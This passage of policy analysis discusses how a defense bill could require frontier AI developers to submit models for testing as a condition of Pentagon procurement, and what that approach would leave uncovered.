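A defense bill could also follow Section 508 by letting the Pentagon buy frontier models only from developers that submit them for testing. Trump might find this easier to accept than a licensing law, since his administration already uses contracts to impose conditions on developers. A statute would also avoid the argument over the president's own procurement power. It would still not cover a developer that stopped selling to the Pentagon.
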